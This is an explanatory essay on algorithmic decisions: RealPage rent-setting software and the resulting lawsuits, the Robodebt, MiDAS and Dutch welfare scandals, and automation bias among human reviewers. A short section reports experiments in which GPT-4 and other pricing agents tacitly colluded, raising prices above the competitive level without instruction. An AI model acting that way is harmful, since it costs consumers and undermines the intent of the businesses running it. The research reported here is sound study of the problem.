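RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, changed rents in much smaller steps. Jeffrey Roper, one of the developers of its YieldStar program, had worked on pricing at Alaska Airlines in the 1980s, according to a 2022 ProPublica investigation by Heather Vogell that led to many lawsuits. Roper told Vogell that leasing agents had "too much empathy" compared with a computer.

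The fullest account of the software is the Department of Justice's complaint. It is one side's version and no court has tested it at trial, but much of it quotes RealPage's own documents.

Every night, landlords that used YieldStar or its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), sent RealPage details of their leases, including the rent after discounts and the number of people who had visited or applied. The two programs covered about 3 million apartments. RealPage's other products, such as its property management software, gave it data on more than 16 million, including some whose landlords still set rents by hand.

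AIRM forecast how many apartments of each type would fall vacant in a building and how many applications would come in. If leasing ran ahead of or behind the forecast, the program recommended a different rent. When leasing matched the forecast, it still recommended an increase if competitors' rents had gone up, to maintain the building's position relative to them. It set the size of the change by estimating how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent. It never recommended a rent below the range of competitors' rents, but it could recommend one above it. RealPage told one landlord that competitors' data could turn a $10 increase into a $50 one on a given day.

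Once a manager had entered a rent for each floor plan, the software calculated a price for every apartment, start date and lease length. If too many leases were due to end in twelve months, it raised the price of a twelve-month lease to steer tenants towards eleven or thirteen months. RealPage strongly recommended a setting that made this step also use data on when competitors' leases would expire. With that setting on, even a manager who rejected every recommendation would have charged rents that partly reflected competitors' private information.

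### Making yes easier than no

The manager had until 9:30 each morning to accept the recommendations, keep the previous day's rents or enter her own. She could accept all the recommendations at once, but had to reject them one at a time and give a written reason for each. RealPage wanted a reason its model could not account for, such as construction nearby, and did not count preferring a different price. A RealPage pricing advisor read the explanation, and if he disagreed, he took it to the manager's boss. One client complained that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

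Bank supervisors are also wary of overrides, but a bank's own managers review them, whereas here the reviewer worked for the company that had made the recommendation.

The software could also accept its own recommendations. By default, auto-accept approved changes of up to 3% in a day and 8% in a week, though a landlord could change the limits or turn the feature off. On a $2,000 apartment, the defaults allowed an increase of $60 in a day or $160 in a week without anyone looking at it, and four weeks at the limit would take the rent past $2,700. Auto-accept is the step from level 5 to level 6 on the automation scale, where the computer no longer needs approval to act.

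RealPage trained its advisors to move clients gradually toward accepting price recommendations automatically. If a landlord did not want auto-accept, the advisor would suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, so that it approved nothing. After that, they would discuss widening the limits slightly rather than whether to use auto-accept at all. Internal training material described the aim as building enough trust that clients would eventually let the feature "accept all recommendations".

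A landlord's head of pricing who approved the 3% and 8% limits in writing had explicitly decided to delegate. One who started at 0% and gradually widened the limits may have reached the same settings without ever explicitly deciding to delegate. The complaint does not show how many landlords did each. Landlords did discuss the settings with each other. In 2018 Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, gave its standard auto-accept limits to its competitor Willow Bridge, which had asked for them.

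How often landlords accepted the recommendations depends on what counts as accepting. RealPage counted a final rent within 1% of the recommendation, and by that measure landlords accepted 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The company has said in its defense that landlords make their own decisions and accept fewer than half of its recommendations. The Department of Justice replied that nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%.

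The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. For a $2,000 recommendation, any rent from $1,900 to $2,100 is within 5%. If the recommendation is close to yesterday's rent, a manager who ignored the software and left the rent alone would also fall within that range. RealPage's 1% measure understates the software's influence because it leaves out managers who moved only partway toward a recommendation, as well as adjustments to individual apartments. Settling the matter would require knowing the rent each manager would have chosen without a recommendation, which nobody recorded.

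### What the settlements and new laws changed

The federal government, joined by several states, sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government in November 2025. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on May 19, 2026, that a judge had approved the deal. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station.

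Under the settlement, RealPage may not use competing landlords' private data to calculate a recommendation, with a few exceptions. It may still train its models on such data if they are at least twelve months old and do not come from leases still in force. The software must let recommended rents fall as far below the competitors' range as they can rise above it, and RealPage may not make it harder to reject a recommendation than to accept one. The software may still offer auto-accept, but each landlord has to choose its own limits, and a default of 3% a day is no longer allowed. The terms last seven years at most unless a court extends them.

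The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* called the federal case "much ado about nothing" and told landlords they could carry on mostly as before. That fairly describes how much software they may use, but it understates the change in data, because a program cannot learn what a competitor did yesterday from last year's leases.

Renters also sued. The settlement fund is $359,925,000 for people who rented apartments priced with the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing. Strupp (2026) reported in November that the court had approved the settlements, in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

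Other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage wants the states' claims dismissed as moot and that the states are resisting. A jury was due to hear Washington, D.C.'s case in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. So there is still no verdict on the main question, whether landlords break the law by taking recommendations from the same program.

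Some states have responded with legislation. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools and analyzes information from several owners, even if the information is public. RealPage sued the next month, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech. California's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers every industry. It bars companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone into adopting a price such an algorithm recommends. Connecticut's restrictions on rent software took effect the same day. Colorado's legislature also passed a ban, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it in May 2025, partly because he thought the software could help identify vacant homes.

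### Programs that learn not to undercut

RealPage's landlords at least shared a supplier. Economists have also asked whether separate programs could learn to keep prices high with no shared data and no instruction to do so. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues published the best-known experiment in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They simulated a market with two sellers, each using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The program keeps a table of how much profit it expects in the long run from each price, given what both sellers charged last time. After each round it updates one entry:

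new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for next round)

Here α sets how fast each program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. The researchers scored profits on a scale where 0 is what sellers make when they compete and 1 is what they would make as a single monopoly. The programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to lower its price, the other lowered its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices rose back to roughly their earlier levels. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to prosecute because competition law mostly applies to agreements. With four sellers, profits were lower than with two but still above the competitive level.

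The main objection is that real markets are much messier than simulations. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years, although a company could first train its program on simulated competitors. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin have argued that some of these high prices come from programs that stop experimenting too soon, which would make the prices more a mistake than a strategy.

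Language models do not need the long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, had GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers, and the prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such models also work from plain-language instructions in many settings, which makes them plausible tools for real companies. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, small differences in the instructions had a large effect. Prices were higher with a prompt that stressed long-run profit than with one that added that lower prices could bring more sales. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which reused the setup with GPT-4o, labels the two prompts "collusive" and "competitive". Neither prompt told the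 model to collude, and a shop owner who typed in the first would probably think of it as ordinary business advice.

Most of these experiments put nearly identical programs against each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that real companies use different models, instructions and information. It tests sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 that differ in patience and other traits, and finds that collusion is easily disrupted. This is more reassuring for markets where every seller builds its own system than for those where most sellers buy the same one.

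### Gas stations and apartments

The best evidence from a real market comes from German gas stations, which have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used these reports to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its prices, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to a nearby competitor. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

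Stations with no local competitor did not earn higher margins after adopting the pricing programs. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 28% in the 2020 version of the study, and the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024 found the same pattern. The increase took about a year to appear, roughly what one would expect if the programs were learning not to undercut each other.

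Inferring adoption from behavior is a weakness, because a station might also start changing its prices more often after getting a new manager or facing a change in local competition. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how widely the rest of its brand had adopted the software. Random errors in the classification would mostly make the effect look smaller. If the software only helped stations judge demand, which is the most likely harmless explanation, stations without competitors should have gained as well.

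For apartments, the efficiency argument is stronger. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared US buildings with and without pricing software and found that those with it raised rents faster in booms and cut them faster in downturns to fill empty units. In their model of the market, coordination between users also explained the data better than independent pricing did, and they estimated its cost at about $25 a month per apartment. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 in December 2024, under different assumptions. RealPage's lawyer, quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025), maintains that the company's use of private data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, since tenants usually pay less than the advertised rent.

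The two findings are compatible, because software can make each landlord better at pricing and also make all of them compete less. The German result is more convincing evidence of harm because the stations without competitors provide a comparison that the rental studies lack.

### What one seller can take back

A seller can switch off its own pricing software at any time and regain control over its price. But that control is worth less than it used to be if competitors' software responds within minutes.

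Suppose a gas station sells 5,000 liters a day and earns 8 cents on each, or €400. Cutting its price by 2 cents would raise sales to 8,000 liters a day while the station across the road charges more. If the other manager checks prices once a day, the first station earns €480 that day. If the other station's software matches the cut within five minutes, customers have no reason to switch, and the first station still sells about 5,000 liters but earns only 6 cents on each, or €300. Its manager will probably leave the price alone, as will other managers who do the same calculation. The software only has to match the cut before customers switch stations, so it doesn't need the microsecond speed of share-trading programs.

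Pricing algorithms can raise prices even if retailers never agree to do so and the algorithms don't learn. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied five online retailers of allergy medicine, some of which changed their prices every hour and others once a week. They estimated that fast, automatic reactions to competitors made prices about 5% higher than if all the retailers had set prices at the same time and none could react faster than the others. A retailer that went back to setting prices by hand would only react more slowly to its competitors.

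Similarly, a landlord could cancel its YieldStar license but could not stop its competitors from using the program. RealPage's promotional material quoted a client who got chills thinking about "what a disadvantage we'd be at" if others had YieldStar and it did not. A landlord that canceled but kept RealPage's property management software would also have continued supplying its competitors with data until the settlement restricted how RealPage could use it.

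Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, is one of the landlords now changing their pricing systems. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that, under the settlement proposed in July, Willow Bridge may not use competitors' private data or pool data from the different owners whose buildings it manages. It may price its apartments with its own program, RaMI, and does not have to return to having managers choose rents themselves.

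## How welfare agencies automated accusations of fraud and debt

Someone who gets a debt notice from a welfare agency can't switch to another agency, whereas a tenant who thinks software has set her rent too high can look for another apartment. In some places, the agency can also take the alleged debt from the recipient's wages or tax refund before a judge reviews the case.

### Choosing a file and finding a debt

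Suppose Dana, an Australian, receives unemployment benefit for ten months and reports earning $7,800 in that time. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $9,000 over the full year. The $1,200 difference may be income she hid, income she earned in the two months after she left the benefit, or a mistake by her employer.

Before 2015, an Australian compliance officer sorted out such cases by hand, according to the Royal Commission on the scheme known as Robodebt, whose overview chapter appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The officer checked the file and asked the recipient to explain the difference. If that didn't settle it, the officer required the employer to give details of what it had paid. The officer could decide that the recipient owed money only after these checks.

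This procedure involves deciding which files to examine and then whether a debt exists. Software can be good enough for the first decision but far too inaccurate for the second. Suppose 1,000 files show a mismatch, and 50 of those people were actually overpaid. Officers who pick 100 files at random will find about five of them. With a program that is three times as good at picking files, they will find 15. That is a big improvement if officers check the files, but if the agency treats the program's choices as findings, it falsely accuses the other 85 people.

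### Why agencies wanted software

The agencies' best argument for automation was that they had too many files and too few staff. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, quotes an internal email with the Australian figures. Tax records for 2013–14 pointed to possible errors by 260,000 benefit recipients, but the department could review only about 30,000 a year, so clearing that one year's mismatches would have taken more than eight years.

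Benefit overpayments can be large. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid about £9.5 billion, or 3.3% of its benefit spending, in the year to March 2025, and that fraud accounted for roughly two-thirds of this. Agencies also say, correctly, that software is more consistent than officers, who may treat the same file differently. But a program with a bad rule makes the same error for everyone.

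Fraud is also easy to overestimate. The evidence before the Royal Commission was that Australia's welfare system had very little of it. Many recipients had irregular earnings and pay periods that did not match the fortnights for which they had to report income, so honest people made mistakes.

An agency could accept any of these arguments and keep checking. Australia could have used software to choose the 30,000 most promising files each year, but that would not have produced the savings its officials later promised.

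### How averaging became the default

In Australia, the Department of Human Services paid benefits and pursued debts, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and the law. In early 2014, compliance staff at Human Services began asking why they had to verify tax data at all. A paper that March proposed showing the data to recipients, who could phone to discuss it or do nothing. If they did nothing, the department would apply the data to their record.

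The data showed what each employer had paid over a period that was often a whole tax year, but the law set benefits according to income in each fortnight. Human Services planned to estimate fortnightly income by averaging, which means dividing the total evenly among the fortnights. Officers had used averaging for decades, but normally only after trying and failing to get the real figures. Under the new plan it became the default. Recipients who disagreed now had to prove what they had earned, whereas previously an officer had to establish the debt.

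The following example uses a simplified benefit rule. A person with no earnings gets $600 a fortnight. The first $100 of earnings makes no difference, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents, so for earnings between $100 and $1,300

benefit = 600 − 0.5 × (earnings − 100)

and above $1,300 there is no benefit.

Lee earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights, at $2,000 each, and then has no work for the other 13. He claims nothing while he is working. Afterwards he correctly reports no earnings and gets $600 a fortnight. Averaging spreads his $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which makes $1,000 each, and the benefit for someone earning $1,000 is $150. The department therefore concludes that it overpaid Lee by $450 in every fortnight he was out of work:

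13 × (600 − 150) = $5,850

Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, which would bring his bill to $6,435. Lee owes nothing.

The tax office would also record $26,000 for a woman who earned $1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it, and she really would owe $450 for each fortnight she claimed. A program that has only the annual total can't tell the two of them apart. It also needs their payslips, or confirmation from an employer of when they did the work.

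Averaging gives the right answer for some people. Someone who earns $400 in one fortnight and $800 in the next gets $450 and then $250 under this rule, the same total as for two fortnights at $600. But averaging fails badly when people move in and out of work. Peter Whiteford, who analyzed the method for the Royal Commission and summarized his findings on Austaxpolicy, notes that such movement is common among people without standard full-time jobs. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

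### What the cabinet proposal left out

Officials at Social Services saw the legal problem before the scheme existed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that in November 2014 the department's policy staff advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law and that they couldn't see how anyone would defend such debts in court. In December a department lawyer wrote, more cautiously, that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework."

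Scott Morrison became Australia's Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014 and soon asked for ways to protect the integrity of welfare payments. The Department of Human Services offered him several proposals, including the one that became known as Robodebt, which it estimated would bring in $1.2 billion. The proposal covered 866,857 mismatches, from three tax years, between tax records and the income that welfare recipients had reported. Reviewing them manually, at 30,000 a year, would have taken almost 29 years.

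On 22 January 2015, officials from Social Services and Human Services discussed the plan by phone. Andrew Whitecross of Social Services said that averaging could at most identify a possible discrepancy, and that staff would need more information before they could find a debt. By Whitecross's account, Mark Withnell, who ran compliance work at Human Services, did not dispute this. Withnell replied that his department lacked the staff to collect the information, and that it would not reach $1.2 billion in savings if it left out the doubtful cases. This exchange is the clearest evidence that the manual checks were removed because the savings estimate depended on it.

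That afternoon a member of Withnell's department drafted a question to its lawyers about averaging, but her director told her to hold off. Less than an hour later, Withnell deleted the references to averaging from the description of the plan. The executive minute that Morrison signed on 20 February did not mention averaging, but it recorded Social Services' advice that the law would have to change. Morrison agreed that the two departments should keep working on that.

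The warning was gone a week later. Withnell told Social Services that a revised plan would not use averaging to calculate debts. He then had his staff write in the proposal for cabinet that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed" and required no legislation. In March, lawyers at Social Services still thought it would require legislation, but Human Services did not add their advice. A cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March as part of a portfolio budget submission with 51 proposals.

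The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped. The department still planned 866,857 reviews, and its savings estimate had fallen only to $1.1 billion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services, and that four of the others it investigated, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The committee had the authority to delegate, and its approval is on record, but it was given a document that denied the key change.

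### Twenty thousand letters a week

In 2015, Human Services ran pilots in which staff handled cases manually but relied on tax data whenever a recipient did not respond. Only about 40% responded, so the department could expect most people to end up with debts based on averaged income. It never properly evaluated the pilots. In September 2016 it expanded from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week.

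The department tried to keep its own staff out of the process. According to the Royal Commission, it deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some welfare recipients had moved and never got the letter.

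Responding could be as risky as staying silent. The website showed people their annual earnings and asked them to confirm the amount, which many did because it was correct. Nobody warned them that the department would then spread it over the year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of everyone the online system had dealt with. The notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debts.

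The Royal Commission also found that the online system failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer questions. It became clear that the scheme would never produce the expected savings, partly because of the cost of these staff and partly because officials had overestimated the number and size of the debts.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a report on a later system, quotes the Royal Commission's view that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. The 2015 pilots complicate this view slightly, because staff handled those cases but followed the same rule about silence. Simply having a person on the file would therefore not have helped someone like Lee, who needed an officer with the time and instructions to phone his employer.

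### The tribunal rulings and the end of Robodebt

By January 2017, newspapers were widely reporting demonstrably false debts and a young man's suicide. Ministers defended the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, investigated its legality. Officials at Social Services first gave him only a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In his April report, he did not question whether the law allowed averaging, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

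Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services should have referred these rulings to Social Services, which could then have appealed. Instead it corrected the individual cases as the tribunal directed and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalized.

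Two cases in the Federal Court changed the government's position. In the first, the department recalculated the debt of the woman who sued as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Its lawyers also suggested seeking advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on the basis of tax data alone.

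Redress has taken much longer. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the government announced on 29 May 2020 that it would refund what people had paid on debts based wholly or partly on income averaging, and it later reduced unpaid debts of this kind to zero. The Royal Commission put the refunds at $746 million for about 381,000 people and the canceled debts at $1.751 billion.

A class action settled for $112 million in 2020, before the Royal Commission showed how much officials knew. In June 2026 a judge approved another $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the compensation should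 reach people before the end of 2026.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One would require budget proposals to include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. Had this rule been in place, the cabinet would have seen the objections of Social Services. Another recommendation is that agencies let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

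### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan began using software to decide unemployment fraud cases. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost around $50 million. Like Robodebt, it generated claims that people owed money, but it also generated findings that they had lied.

Claimants later described the process in a federal lawsuit. When a claimant's records disagreed with an employer's, MiDAS sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether she had intentionally given false information, often through an online account she had stopped using. If she did not reply within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The claimants said MiDAS also spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter, the same mistake the Australian system made over longer periods.

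Fraud requires intent, which a wage record doesn't show. MiDAS inferred intent when a claimant didn't respond or had ticked a particular box. State law at the time allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a claimant accused of wrongly taking $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the system also reviewed six years of old claims, going back to 2007.

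According to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017), MiDAS flagged more than 50,000 potential frauds by August 2015, and an initial state review found that 93% were wrong. That percentage probably doesn't apply to all 50,000, because InsuranceNewsNet reports that it covers findings no person had reviewed and that the state had by then confirmed just over 20,000 errors. The state later re-examined more cases, and the University of Michigan (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

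An error rate of 93% means that about one accusation in 14 was right. Software that inaccurate might be barely worth using to choose files, provided an officer checked each one before writing to anybody. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had also imposed the fines automatically.

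Claimants sued in 2015 over what the Michigan Attorney General (2022) called the wrongful seizure of their paychecks, tax refunds and other assets without due process. The state fought the case for seven years and agreed to pay $20 million only after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could recover money. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. It would come to $500 each if shared among 40,000 people, but Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone wrongly accused was eligible. The state limited it to people from whom it had first taken money after a certain date.

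### All or nothing in the Netherlands

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits affair than in the Australian and Michigan cases, although people often describe the affair as the work of an algorithm. The Dutch tax office pays parents a share of their childcare costs in advance and checks their claims later. In 2013 journalists revealed that organized groups had used Bulgarian citizens to claim Dutch benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher enforcement.

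That year the tax office began to use a risk model for childcare benefit. The model learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. It scored each new application, using Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, and sent the riskiest to an official for review. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the official received no information about why the score was high. The official therefore could not tell what to check, or notice when an applicant's foreign nationality had raised the score.

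The model only selected cases, and the ruin came from how the tax office then handled them. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the office reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 of her own contribution had to pay back all of it. The office also decided that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which generally barred them from repaying in affordable installments. Others came under suspicion without any risk score, because officials investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to all the parents who used them.

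In 2019 a committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner studied one of those group investigations, which affected about 300 parents, and found that the tax office had been institutionally biased against them. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice. It blamed Parliament for passing a law with no room for individual circumstances, officials and ministers for how they enforced it, and the administrative courts for upholding the results. The highest of those courts had accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years before deciding in October 2019 that the law allowed proportionate repayment. The government resigned in January 2021, and it promised each affected parent at least €30,000.

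The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax office had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including in the risk model. It later fined the office €2.75 million.

The parliamentary committee seems right to have put most of the blame on the law and the people applying it. Without the nationality indicator, the model would have selected a fairer mix of parents for review, but the tax office would still have demanded back a year's benefit over a few hundred missing euros. If officials had asked parents to repay just what they owed, a bad risk score would have meant only some lost time and worry for most parents.

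### Amsterdam tries a model and drops it

After this affair, Amsterdam set out to build a fair model. The city gave unusual access to Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, whose 2025 investigation is the fullest account of the project.

The model, Smart Check, assessed new welfare applications and picked out those that might contain errors for an investigator to examine. It used 15 characteristics, which did not include nationality, gender or age. The city chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, much as a credit scorecard does, so an investigator could see what had raised a score, which the Dutch tax official could not.

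When the city tested the first version, it wrongly flagged applicants who were not Dutch more often than those who were, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. The bias probably came from the training data, which covered people caseworkers had chosen to investigate in the past. The developers reweighted the data to correct this. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project altogether.

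In 2023 Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applications for about three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did without being better at finding errors. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November.

Amsterdam could easily stop using Smart Check because caseworkers were still doing their jobs, and their results gave the city a baseline for judging the model. Australia also ran pilots, but its government had already included the expected savings in its budget, so a bad result would have created a shortfall. Dropping Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's system fair, though. The city went back to relying on caseworkers whose past decisions had probably caused the model's initial bias, and nobody has tested their decisions as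 thoroughly as the model's.

### Sweden and the United Kingdom

Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to investigate. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis showing that the system wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes more often than others. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inquiry and closed it in 2025 because the agency had stopped using the system.

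The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal analysis, released in 2024 after a freedom of information request, found significant disparities in whom the model flagged by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department kept using the model, arguing that a member of staff always makes the decision.

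The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 adds a much larger source of leads by letting the department require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the rules, for example by holding more than the £16,000 savings limit for Universal Credit. The department planned to introduce the searches gradually from 2026. Some compensation payments don't count towards the limit, so a balance above it doesn't prove that anyone has broken the rules. The act requires an official to look into the case before changing anyone's benefit.

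## Whether a human reviewer still decides

Britain requires an official to look into a case before changing anyone's benefit. Safeguards of this kind are common and easy to promise, but a reviewer is a real check on an algorithm only if she has time to examine the case, information that does not come from the algorithm, authority to change the result, and no reason to fear using that authority. An organization can undermine any of these conditions while still requiring her approval.

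### How a check stops working

Of the things a reviewer needs to decide a case, time is the easiest to remove. In two months of 2022, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had picked out, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company records that ProPublica described in 2023. Cigna replied that the process sped up payments and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. A doctor signed each rejection, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file. Auto-accept in rent-setting software let its recommendations take effect without any human review.

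Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs something to compare the result with. The Dutch tax officials, who received risk scores without explanations, had little to check them against. A reviewer who sees only the data the program used may catch a mistake in the calculation, but to discover that the data are wrong, she has to phone the employer or meet the applicant.

Officials can have legal discretion that the software does not let them use. In 2022, Australia changed its rules to give officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the system applying the rules was not updated, so it kept cancelling payments without the discretion step for more than two years. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* reports 964 automatic cancellations. The agencies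 accepted all seven recommendations in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), which included setting up processes to ensure that automated decisions are lawful.

Fear of blame is harder to see in an organization's documents, but a simple calculation shows how strong it can be. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 60% chance that a score is wrong. If she follows a wrong score, she can point to the software, so she rates the trouble with her manager at 2 points on a private scale. If she overrides a correct score, the mistake is hers alone, and she rates the trouble at 10. Her expected trouble is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points if she follows the score and 0.4 × 10 = 4 points if she overrides it. She therefore follows a score she believes is probably wrong, and she would have to be more than 83% sure it was wrong before overriding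 it became the safer choice for her.

Alex Albright, an economist, studied bail judges in Kentucky who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. This let her separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk score behind it. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions about 40% more common. Her explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if the person they released went on to commit a crime.

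### Following bad advice in the laboratory

Even when all four conditions hold, people may not use their freedom. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Human Factors* in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it.

In a classic 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do three flight-simulator tasks at once. The volunteers did two by hand. An automatic system did the third, watching the engine gauges and dealing with faults, and the volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it switched between good and poor every ten minutes. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges missed very little,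 so the problem was mainly one of attention, with people who had several tasks no longer checking the one that seemed to be going well.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people catch a computer aid's mistakes when they can see the correct information. Student volunteers flew a simulated aircraft with or without the aid, and the researchers told them that the gauges were completely reliable and the aid was not. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those flying without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. In later experiments, adding a second crew member did not help, but telling students that they would have to justify their overall performance or accuracy did, which is different from making them justify each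 override.

Experienced radiologists do somewhat better. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Language models explain their advice fluently, which might make mistakes easier to spot or to believe. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The physicians worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice on each. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning,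 compared with 85% for the group with error-free advice.

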